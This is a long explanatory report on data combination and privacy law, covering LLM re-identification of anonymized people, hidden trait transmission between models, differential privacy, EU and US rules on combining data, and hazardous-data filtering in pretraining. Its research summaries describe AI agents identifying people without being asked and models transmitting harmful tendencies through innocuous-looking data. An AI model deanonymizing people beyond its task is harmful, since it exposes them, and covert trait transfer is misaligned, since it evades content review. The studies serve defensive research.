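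Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching large sets of accounts. A model summarizes each person's posts, a search finds profiles with similar summaries, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence score. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the method linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an adapted version of the Netflix technique. Without the final comparison, it linked only 4.4 percent. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across different film communities, it correctly matched 2.8 percent. They acknowledge that people who link their real profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

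An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary analytical task and pairs of datasets, one anonymized and one with names. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers also repeated the Netflix attack with just two ratings per person, after altering some of the stars and dates. Given only instructions in plain English, GPT-5 found the right record among 1,000 in 79.2 percent of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53.3 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the specialist method.

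*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the clearest test of anonymization itself. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, removed the direct identifiers, and asked 15 model set-ups to name each person. The best five correctly named 47 to 48 percent. Three models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Wen and Li then took a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified and masked all the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them.

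Ordinary redacted interviews are much safer than these figures suggest, because most people have less information about them online. The AI company Anthropic has published 1,250 redacted interviews with people about their use of AI. Wen and Li could verify a match in 43 of them, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including some where the search led only to a small group, such as the coauthors of a scientific paper. Nobody outside the company can confirm these matches. However, removing the name offers little protection to a person with an unusual job and a public profile.

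Telling the model not to identify anyone is an output rule, and it works only partly. In Wen and Li's experiments, a privacy instruction reduced correct identifications from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where the model withheld the name, its searches had already found the name, so anyone who can read the search results can still get it.

### Joining facts scattered through training data

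A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and a place they called "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. That distance places the city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney, a second distance narrows it to about two points, and a third usually fixes its location. The model learned that City 50337 was Paris, although this was not stated in any document.

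The researchers left out all cities within 2,000 kilometres of City 50337 and added errors to the distances. After training, the model could often say which country the city was in and what people ate there, without writing out any calculation. In other tests, models trained on single coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could state the formula that connected them.

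This ability was unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the formulas, and the experiments trained them on thousands of examples about a few hidden facts, whereas clues in ordinary training data are rarer and messier. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so current models can probably do more than the 2024 results show. A model might therefore infer dangerous knowledge even after developers delete the documents that state it. The result also makes it more plausible that pricing software could learn one landlord's habits from thousands of old leases.

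### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Treutlein and his co-authors used clues that a person could have pieced together, but some training data carry information that no reader can see. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. The researchers call this subliminal learning. It also occurred when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour, and when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

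Part of the explanation is mathematical. A model's answers all depend on the same set of numbers, its parameters. The instruction to love owls slightly changes how the teacher produces everything, including lists of numbers. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarizes a theorem showing that, if the student and teacher began with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's on average. The theorem doesn't establish how strongly a particular trait will transfer, or cover students that began with different parameters.

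Filtering by content is a poor defence. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original filter discarded between 23 and 38 percent of the number data, and the student model still acquired the trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's, but it scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students picked up a teacher's preferences from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, although the effect was strong for only two of five animals.

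Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in one family of models, a smaller one in another and almost none in a third. In the most susceptible model, training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from 0.06 to 78 percent. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

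Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect comes from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a training shortcut that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. In their tests, the student picked up the trait most strongly when this set was neither very small nor very large, and the trait disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also tended to disappear if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría also used LoRA, so their successful replication doesn't answer this objection. The original experiments on OpenAI's models don't settle it either, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

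Even so, many companies use LoRA, so a rule about training data should not rely on inspecting what the data appear to be about. A rule based on the data's source would be safer. It could bar a developer from training on another model's output unless that model also complied with the restriction. The experiments do not show that pricing habits pass between models in this way, but a source rule would cover that risk without anyone having to detect the signal.

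### A limit that adds up

The rules on aggregation, age and anonymity usually apply to each release separately. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced differential privacy, a mathematical standard that also accounts for all earlier releases. The publisher adds random noise to each result so that nobody can learn much about any one record, whatever else they know.

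Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M satisfies the standard at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, any result is almost as likely with one version of the record as with the other, so the result reveals little about which version is true. A common method adds noise to the figure. The average size of the noise is the most that one record could change the figure, divided by ε. Suppose a hub publishes the average of 100 rents, all between $1,000 and $3,000. Changing one rent can move the average by at most $20. With ε at 0.1, the noise averages $200, which is too much for the figure to be useful. With 10,000 rents, the noise averages only $2.

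Each release about the same record weakens the privacy protection, and the values of ε add up. Suppose someone knows every rent in the dataset but one, and thinks it equally likely that the remaining tenant pays $2,000 or $2,200. Each release can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If the rent stays the same and the hub publishes a new figure every month with ε = 0.1, the protection declines as follows.

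| Releases | Total ε | Most the odds can change | Highest possible confidence in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5 percent |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.3 times | 76.9 percent |
| 36 | 3.6 | 36.6 times | 97.3 percent |

These totals are worst cases, and more refined calculations give lower ones when there are many releases. But the table shows why the hub can't call any monthly report safe without counting the others. To keep the total at 0.1 for a year, the hub would have to add 12 times as much noise to each figure.

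A regulator applying the standard must also decide whom to protect. If each lease is protected at an ε of 0.1, the total for a landlord with 500 leases is 500 × 0.1 = 50, which guarantees the landlord practically nothing. If the hub instead averages one figure from each of five landlords, a single landlord can move the result by $400, and the noise at an ε of 0.1 would average $4,000. An average of five competitors' figures therefore cannot be both accurate and private in this strict sense.

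Differential privacy lets a model learn general patterns by design. A lender could train a model under a strict privacy limit and still learn that people in certain postcodes default more often, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one borrower. Differential privacy therefore protects against re-identification, but not against proxies or software that learns how a whole market responds to higher rents.

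### Thresholds written for human readers

Gillis and Spiess observe in *Big Data and Discrimination* that anti-discrimination rules on credit pricing developed around human decision-makers. The thresholds in competition law did too. Five contributors and a three-month delay make sense if the reader is a manager with one report and an afternoon to study it. That manager might subtract the firm's own figures from an average, but would be unlikely to compare it with ten years of earlier reports, local news and planning records.

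Software can do this for every report. Suppose an industry total falls from 100 million pounds of chicken in March to 92 million in April, and a local newspaper reports that one plant closed on 31 March. If nothing else changed, the plant produced about 8 million pounds a month. Both totals could satisfy a rule on the number of contributors, and the plant's output could still be calculated from the difference between them.

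Thresholds remain useful, because coarser data leave more possible explanations for any result, and even a strong model cannot recover a detail that has left no trace. But a regulator can no longer assume that the inference is too laborious to attempt. It would have to set the threshold for a reader who has every earlier release and everything on the public web, and to review a series of reports together. It could also test a sample by asking a capable model to name the firms behind it. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better model might succeed next year with the same data.

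The experiments on language models only indirectly support Mekki's worry that software could learn a competitor's strategy from old and aggregated data. They recovered people's names, a city and a preference for owls, rather than a company's pricing strategy from averaged prices. A direct test would train a model on year-old leases, within the limits of the RealPage judgment, and check whether anyone could recover one landlord's habits from the model.

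## When do privacy and platform laws forbid combining data?

European law forbids the largest online platforms from combining a person's data across services without that person's consent. It also limits the use of personal data for purposes unrelated to the one it was collected for. American law has narrower rules, mainly on matching government records and sending large datasets abroad. Under many of these laws, combining the data is itself a violation, even if a company or agency obtained each piece lawfully.

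### The German case against Facebook

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2019), objected that people could use Facebook only if they let the company collect data about them from Instagram, WhatsApp, and outside websites and apps, and attach it to their Facebook accounts. If a medical website used Facebook's tools, Facebook could link a person's visits there to their account, even if they had never mentioned an illness on Facebook.

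In February 2019 the authority prohibited the company, now called Meta, from combining these sources without separate consent, and barred it from making that consent a condition of using Facebook. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, called this an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data, according to PYMNTS's *Germany decision of Facebook proceeding published*. Meta could still own Instagram but had to keep Instagram's records separate from Facebook's unless the user agreed to combine them. Mundt argued that combining the sources had helped Facebook build a unique database on each user and gain market power.

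The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that a competition authority could base such an order on privacy law, provided that it respects earlier findings by data protection authorities. *The role of EU data protection law*, by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that the Court also considered it incompatible with data protection law to combine data about users' activity on and off Facebook without their explicit, informed consent. The law firm Harneys explains that a company's dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users consented freely, and that the company must prove they did. The Court added that users who refuse must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta and its regulators later disagreed about what that phrase allows.

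Meta gradually introduced controls that let users keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate and block the link to outside websites. Whatever users choose, Meta may still combine data temporarily for security. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, more than five years after its order, and Meta withdrew its appeal. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) stresses that closing the case did not mean every competition concern had been resolved.

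Facebook's users can permit Meta to combine their data because the data describe them. How much data stays separate therefore depends on what users choose and on how Meta presents the choice. In the rent cases, by contrast, landlords cannot make an exchange of rents lawful by agreeing to it, because tenants bear the harm.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU turned the German approach into a general rule in its Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services are important gateways between businesses and their customers. The European Commission decides which companies and services qualify. Unlike in an ordinary antitrust case, the Commission does not have to prove that a particular combination of data harmed competition.

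Article 5(2), published on EUR-Lex, bars a gatekeeper from doing any of the following without the user's consent:

- combining personal data from a listed service with data from its other services or from third parties
- using personal data from a listed service in its separate services, or the reverse
- signing users in to another service in order to combine their data
- using, for advertising, data about people who visit third parties that rely on its services

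If a user refuses consent, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose for a year. It does not need consent in a few cases, such as when it has a legal duty to process the data, but it cannot rely on its own commercial interests as a reason to skip consent.

The rule covers data that cross from one service to another, so its reach depends on where each service ends. If Messenger were a feature of Facebook, Meta would have a stronger argument that it could use Messenger data throughout Facebook without asking users. In June 2026 the EU's General Court upheld Messenger's designation but annulled Facebook Marketplace's, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026). A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons concluded that the Commission has some flexibility in drawing these boundaries but needs solid data to support them.

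### The choice between paying and consenting

In November 2023 Meta offered Europeans a version of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements for a monthly fee, and a free version if they let Meta combine their data for personalized advertising. The European Commission objected in *Commission sends preliminary findings to Meta over its “pay or consent” model* (2024) that Meta may not make access depend on consent and must offer users who refuse a less personalized but equivalent service.

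The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for the period from March 2024, when the duties began to apply, to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalized ads. The Commission was still assessing that option when it imposed the fine, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. Barczentewicz writes in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the published decision left open whether the violation was continuing.

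Meta's main legal argument is that the Court of Justice accepted a paid alternative in 2023. Lamb, a Meta lawyer, complains in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) that other European companies may offer the same choice and Meta may not. The different treatment is deliberate, since the DMA places extra duties on gatekeepers. But Meta's argument from the ruling is serious, because the DMA borrows its definition of consent from the data protection law that the Court was interpreting. The Court accepted a fee "if necessary", though, and those words help the Commission, which wanted Meta to show why it was entitled to charge at all.

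Lamb also reports that the less personalized advertisements use almost 90 percent less data and lead to 70 percent fewer sales or other responses on Meta's own services and 61 percent fewer elsewhere. These are Meta's early results, and they don't measure any benefit to users from keeping their data separate. They also imply that advertisements using about a tenth of the data still got 30 to 39 percent as many responses.

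Meta agreed to present users with a new version of the choice, which the European Commission welcomed in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). Since January 2026, users who choose advertisements over a subscription have had to decide between full and limited personalization. Meta (2026) reports that from March users would no longer be able to dismiss the screen showing this choice, and that it has appealed the fine. The Commission planned to gather evidence on how many people choose each option and with what effect.

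### Using sellers' data to compete with them

Article 6(2) of the DMA protects businesses instead of individuals. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace and sells its own products there, so it can see which of its sellers' products are succeeding and copy them. The article bars a gatekeeper from using its business users' nonpublic data to compete with them. The ban covers individual records, aggregated data, and anything the gatekeeper can infer from customers' clicks, searches and views. It would therefore apply even to an average of five sellers' figures, with no exemption like the one hospitals had under the old US safety zone.

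Unlike Article 5(2), it contains no exception for consent. A seller who depends on the marketplace could hardly refuse a request from its owner.

The ban can encourage sellers to develop new products, because the platform is less able to single out the successful ones to copy, but *Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2022) shows that it can also discourage them. In the paper's model, the platform announces how much it will copy before sellers decide whether to develop anything. It wants to profit from copying, but it also earns fees from sellers and doesn't want to deter them all.

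A simplified version shows both results. Suppose a product with average demand earns its seller $100,000 if the platform doesn't copy it and $20,000 if the platform does. The platform earns $4,000 in fees on it. By copying it, the platform gains the $80,000 that the seller loses, at a fixed cost of $60,000. All these amounts except the fixed cost rise and fall with demand. Potential sellers' development costs are spread evenly between $20,000 and $100,000.

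If the platform copies products that make up a share x of demand, a seller expects to earn 100,000 − 80,000x, so a share 1 − x of potential sellers will go ahead. Without data, the platform has to copy at random, and each copy earns it $20,000 on average. It therefore chooses x to maximize

(1 − x)(4,000 + 20,000x).

The best x is 0.4, which leaves 60 percent of sellers willing to develop a product. With data, the result depends on how demand varies between products.

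| Type of market | Sellers who develop a product if the platform can use the data | Sellers who develop a product under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| One product in ten has ten times the average demand, and the rest sell nothing | 53 percent | 60 percent |
| One product in five has 1.5 times the average demand, and the rest have 0.875 times | 70 percent | 60 percent |

In the first market, copying a hit earns the platform $740,000 after costs, so it is willing to lose many sellers to do it. The ban removes this incentive by hiding which products are hits. In the second market, the data let the platform copy only the better fifth of products. Under a ban, it copies two fifths at random, which drives away more sellers.

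Madsen and Vellodi conclude that, in general, a ban helps innovation when a few products may become enormous successes and hurts it when most products do moderately well. Their result assumes that the platform keeps its promises about copying and does not change its fees in response to the ban. It also assumes that copying an average product is profitable. If it were not, a platform without data would copy nothing, and the ban would encourage innovation as much as possible.

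They also consider a "data patent", which would withhold the data for a set period. A long enough delay always encourages more innovation than a permanent ban, because the platform has a reason to wait for the data instead of copying blindly. The antitrust limits on old records also depend on the data's age, but they make price cuts harder to detect, while a data patent protects a seller's head start.

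### Purpose limitation and AI training

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organizations of every size. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. A shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels may use them to investigate a lost parcel, but it would find it much harder to justify selling them to an insurer that wants to estimate burglary risk.

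If the new use does not rest on consent or a specific law, the organization has to assess whether it is compatible with the original purpose. It considers the link between the two purposes, its relationship with the people concerned, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as encryption. These questions resemble those in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The regulation's rules are looser for scientific research and statistics if suitable safeguards are in place.

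This principle is hard to apply to AI training because a general-purpose model has no single use. A person who posted a restaurant review in 2015 did not have a language model in mind, and the developer may not know whether the model will later write recipes or assess job applicants. Even if the new use is compatible, the developer still needs a legal basis for it. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use.

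In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The proposal would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, but would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also treat further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose without a separate assessment, and would define such research to include work with a commercial aim. Developers would then have less need to justify reusing data collected for another purpose. Companies would still need consent where another EU law explicitly requires it, as Article 5(2) of the DMA does.

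In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It reasoned that putting both sets of posts into one training dataset did not count as combining data under the DMA, because Meta did not deliberately link any particular user's two accounts. This was an interim ruling by a national court, so the EU's own courts could still disagree.

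The distinction makes sense if the rule is meant to prevent detailed profiles of individuals. It works less well if the rule is meant to stop a large company from gaining an advantage that rivals cannot match, because a model can learn from both services without linking anyone's accounts. A model may also link the accounts itself, since language models are good at re-identifying people from their writing.

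Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, argues that bans on combining data conflict with how language models work. She distinguishes learning from one user, which improves the service for that user, from learning across users, which improves it for everyone. She would replace the bans with privacy techniques whose effect a regulator can measure. These techniques would suit cases where the harm comes from exposing a person. Differential privacy, for example, would limit what a model reveals about one Instagram user, but Meta would still benefit commercially from learning from all of them.

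### Inputs banned by the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates systems by their use, but two of its prohibitions depend on where the data came from. Both have applied since February 2025.

The first prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built such a database from billions of online photographs. The ban applies regardless of how accurate the system is. It does not cover a company that checks employees' faces against photographs they supplied, or a developer that collects faces to train a model that generates images of imaginary people.

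An output rule would be weaker here because once the database exists, its owner can search for anyone in it, and a person identified at a protest or a clinic may never find out. The United States has no equivalent national law, though Castro describes an Illinois law that requires companies to get informed consent before collecting face geometry for identification.

The other prohibition concerns social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, a city's library may keep records of late returns to collect fines, and its housing office may rank applicants, but the city may not move families down the housing waiting list because they returned library books late. The prohibition also covers treatment out of proportion to the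 behaviour, even in a related setting.

The ban on social scoring is partly an input rule and partly an output rule. A city violates it only if someone is harmed, but a regulator has to know where the data came from to recognize the violation. The word "unrelated" is also open to dispute. A bank could say that late phone bills are related to a loan, and many lenders would agree.

### When the government combines its own records

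The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share records about individuals. An agency generally needs the person's written consent to disclose a record, but the Act contains many exceptions. The broadest covers a "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record.

The 1988 amendments on computer matching add a procedure for comparing databases. They apply when agencies check eligibility for federal benefits, recover money from benefit programmes, or compare federal personnel or payroll records. The agencies must sign a written agreement that sets out the purpose, legal authority, records and expected savings, and a board within each agency must approve it. If the comparison suggests that somebody is cheating, the agency must normally verify the result and let that person contest it before stopping a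 payment.

This last step is useful because some matches are wrong. If a program compares 10 million benefit recipients with a payroll database and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of them, it will flag 10,000 innocent people. The rules allow the combination but limit what the agency may do with the result. Their main gap is that they don't cover many searches for law enforcement, intelligence or tax purposes.

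In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos". He told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, make sharing between agencies easier, and seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order described keeping records separate as a source of waste and fraud. For example, someone who draws the same benefit in two states is easier to catch if an official can see both states' lists.

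But keeping government data in separate systems also protects people, because it stops an official with access to one system from learning everything the government knows about a person. An executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act, and this one required agencies to follow the law. But it could remove agencies' own stricter rules, and the Act's broad exceptions leave much to the agencies' judgment.

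### Data the government can buy

The matching rules were written for records that agencies hold, but the government can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, reasoning that anyone could buy the same data.

The use of AI to combine purchased data became part of a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI can now assemble these scattered facts into a picture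 of anyone's life. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

A promise to use AI only lawfully does not prevent this kind of profile if buying the data is lawful. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department, later added language against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. That language mentions a source of data as well as a forbidden result. A complete ban on purchased data would be simpler to apply, because nobody would have to decide when analysis becomes surveillance, but it would stop harmless work such as checking a supplier's business address against a commercial directory.

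### Numerical thresholds for bulk data

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 applies numerical limits to sensitive data that might reach foreign governments. It covers transactions that give certain countries, including China and Russia, or people and companies linked to them, access to bulk data about Americans. The rule bans some of these transactions, such as sales by data brokers, and allows others, such as many employment contracts, only with security measures.

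| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data on human molecules, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

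A dataset of Americans becomes more dangerous as it grows, because a foreign government can search it for soldiers, officials or people with debts. These thresholds therefore work in the opposite direction to those in competition law, where a price survey becomes safer as more firms contribute because each is harder to recognize.

The rule applies even to anonymized, encrypted or aggregated data. A supposedly anonymous phone that spends every night at one house and every day at a military base is easy to trace to its owner. The rule also adds up transactions between the same parties over 12 months, so a broker cannot avoid the location threshold by selling records on 600 phones in March and 600 more in June. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest applicable threshold governs the whole dataset.

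The thresholds are easy to check but somewhat arbitrary. Location data on 900 phones may do more damage than data on 5,000 if the 900 belong to intelligence officers. The department partly addressed this by setting no minimum for data linked to government employees or for locations around certain sensitive sites.

### Prices based on personal data

A seller that combines a customer's purchases, location and browsing history can estimate the most that customer will pay. Laws on such pricing mostly require sellers to disclose it. EU consumer law requires online sellers to tell customers when they have personalized a price through automated decisions. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to state next to such a price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data.

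Disclosure leaves the seller free to use any data it likes. Customers learn that they might find a better price elsewhere, but not which facts affected their price or whether they are paying more than others. If every large shop displays the same notice, many customers will probably stop noticing it.

Insurance law has stricter input rules. A 2008 US law bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to set premiums. In the EU, a 2011 Court of Justice ruling barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums on new contracts from December 2012. Insurers may still consider the size of a car's engine, even if men on average drive more powerful cars, so part of the difference in premiums can return through a proxy, as it can under the bans in lending.

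A ban on personalized surcharges alone would be easy to avoid. A shop that wants to charge one customer $6 and another $5 can raise the listed price to $6 and send the second customer a $1 coupon based on the same data. Banning personalized discounts too would close this gap, but some people with little money would lose a discount they now receive.

### The case for regulating outputs instead

In a piece published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro argues for regulating outputs instead of training data. One of his reasons is that, under existing law, courts can treat a model's release of protected personal information like any other unauthorized disclosure. Another is that a developer cannot easily remove the influence of a single record from a finished model, so a right to have data deleted may be impossible to honour without retraining.

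The difficulty of reliably removing a fact from a model can also be a reason to keep the most sensitive facts out from the start. Castro partly agrees, since the legal protection he proposes for developers depends on such filtering.

He also warns that strict rules will push AI development abroad, and notes that U.S. organizations produced 40 notable models, compared with 15 in China and 3 in the EU. He acknowledges that other factors may explain the gap. Investment and computing power are obvious candidates, and China has its own comprehensive personal data law, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of privacy rules.

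Castro's argument is more persuasive for training on public text than for combining data at runtime. He points out that an AI agent with access to a person's email, calendar and professional profiles can reveal connections between sources that used to be separate. An agent that plans a trip needs some of those connections, and its user has asked for them. But an employer could also use the combined data to decide whom to dismiss, and the dismissed employee would not see that it had been used.

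## Does withholding hazardous training data make a general-purpose model safer?

Withholding training data on a hazardous subject leaves a model with less knowledge of it, and anyone who wants to restore that knowledge has to train the model further. In experiments on models with up to about 7 billion parameters, withholding data did little damage to ordinary abilities. But a model that never learned a hazardous fact can still use it when a user or a search tool supplies it. There is also little public evidence about the largest models.

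Developers call the practice data filtering. They mainly filter out information that could help someone build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to screen questions and answers, but both measures leave the knowledge inside the model, where a cleverly worded request may still reach it. They offer the least protection for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run the model without the screening and train it to stop refusing.

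### How filtering works

A developer first has to decide which information is hazardous, which is difficult because the same virology can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Researchers who publish their work usually choose harmless information to stand in for the hazardous kind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used the topics covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of specialist biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

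The developer then scores the documents. Closely examining hundreds of millions of them would take too much computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues worked in two stages. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of documents passed this check and needed no further review. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training did.

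The developer then removes every document above a chosen score, or keeps those documents and masks only the hazardous words. The developer trains a model from scratch on the filtered data, usually adding harmless text to keep the amount of training the same. A second model, trained on the unfiltered data, serves as a comparison.

Both models then take tests of hazardous and ordinary knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can mislead. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version that scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare them.

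### What the main experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their strictest filter, which used only the list of terms, removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main part of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage with more specialist text. A milder filter added the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5 percent of documents there. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not decline overall.

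In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect. They compared six ways of scoring documents and chose to use a small language model trained on labelled examples. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Performance on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the result is weak evidence about models with expert knowledge.

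The study also shows why developers have to train a model to find out whether a filter works. A large model with written instructions was the best scoring method on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter.

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the documents on its target subject, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are on that subject. Suppose 100,000 documents in a dataset of 10 million are hazardous. A classifier with these rates would flag about 223,000 documents, including 125,000 harmless ones, and miss 2,000 hazardous ones. A stricter threshold would catch some of those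 2,000 but remove even more ordinary biology.

### Filtering single words

Filtering tokens instead of documents can preserve more harmless text. A report on farming may contain one sentence about a disease outbreak, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token to distinguish, for example, a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

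After token filtering, the largest model tested predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, but even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective.

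Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model has to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

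Filtering seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much a model has to learn. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge.

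### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering a model's training data withholds the same knowledge from every user, including a laboratory working on a vaccine. A developer could train a second model for vetted users on the full data, but each additional version requires another expensive training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one training run. GRAM adds small modules to every layer, one for each restricted subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared parameters learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The developer can later delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. Since each module can be either kept or deleted,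 four modules allow 16 versions.

An 800-million-parameter GRAM model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. GRAM's performance was also close to that of filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

GRAM handles missing labels better than filtering does. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, the filter let the unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. The filtered model then predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 85 percent of its training. The figure for GRAM was 60 percent, so the model still had considerable ability on those subjects.

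Shilov and colleagues tested a similar method and offer the explanation that once one part of a model specializes in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. In a small bilingual model, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens added only about as much Spanish ability to the remaining parameters as 965,000 tokens normally would. Their method needs 5 to 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

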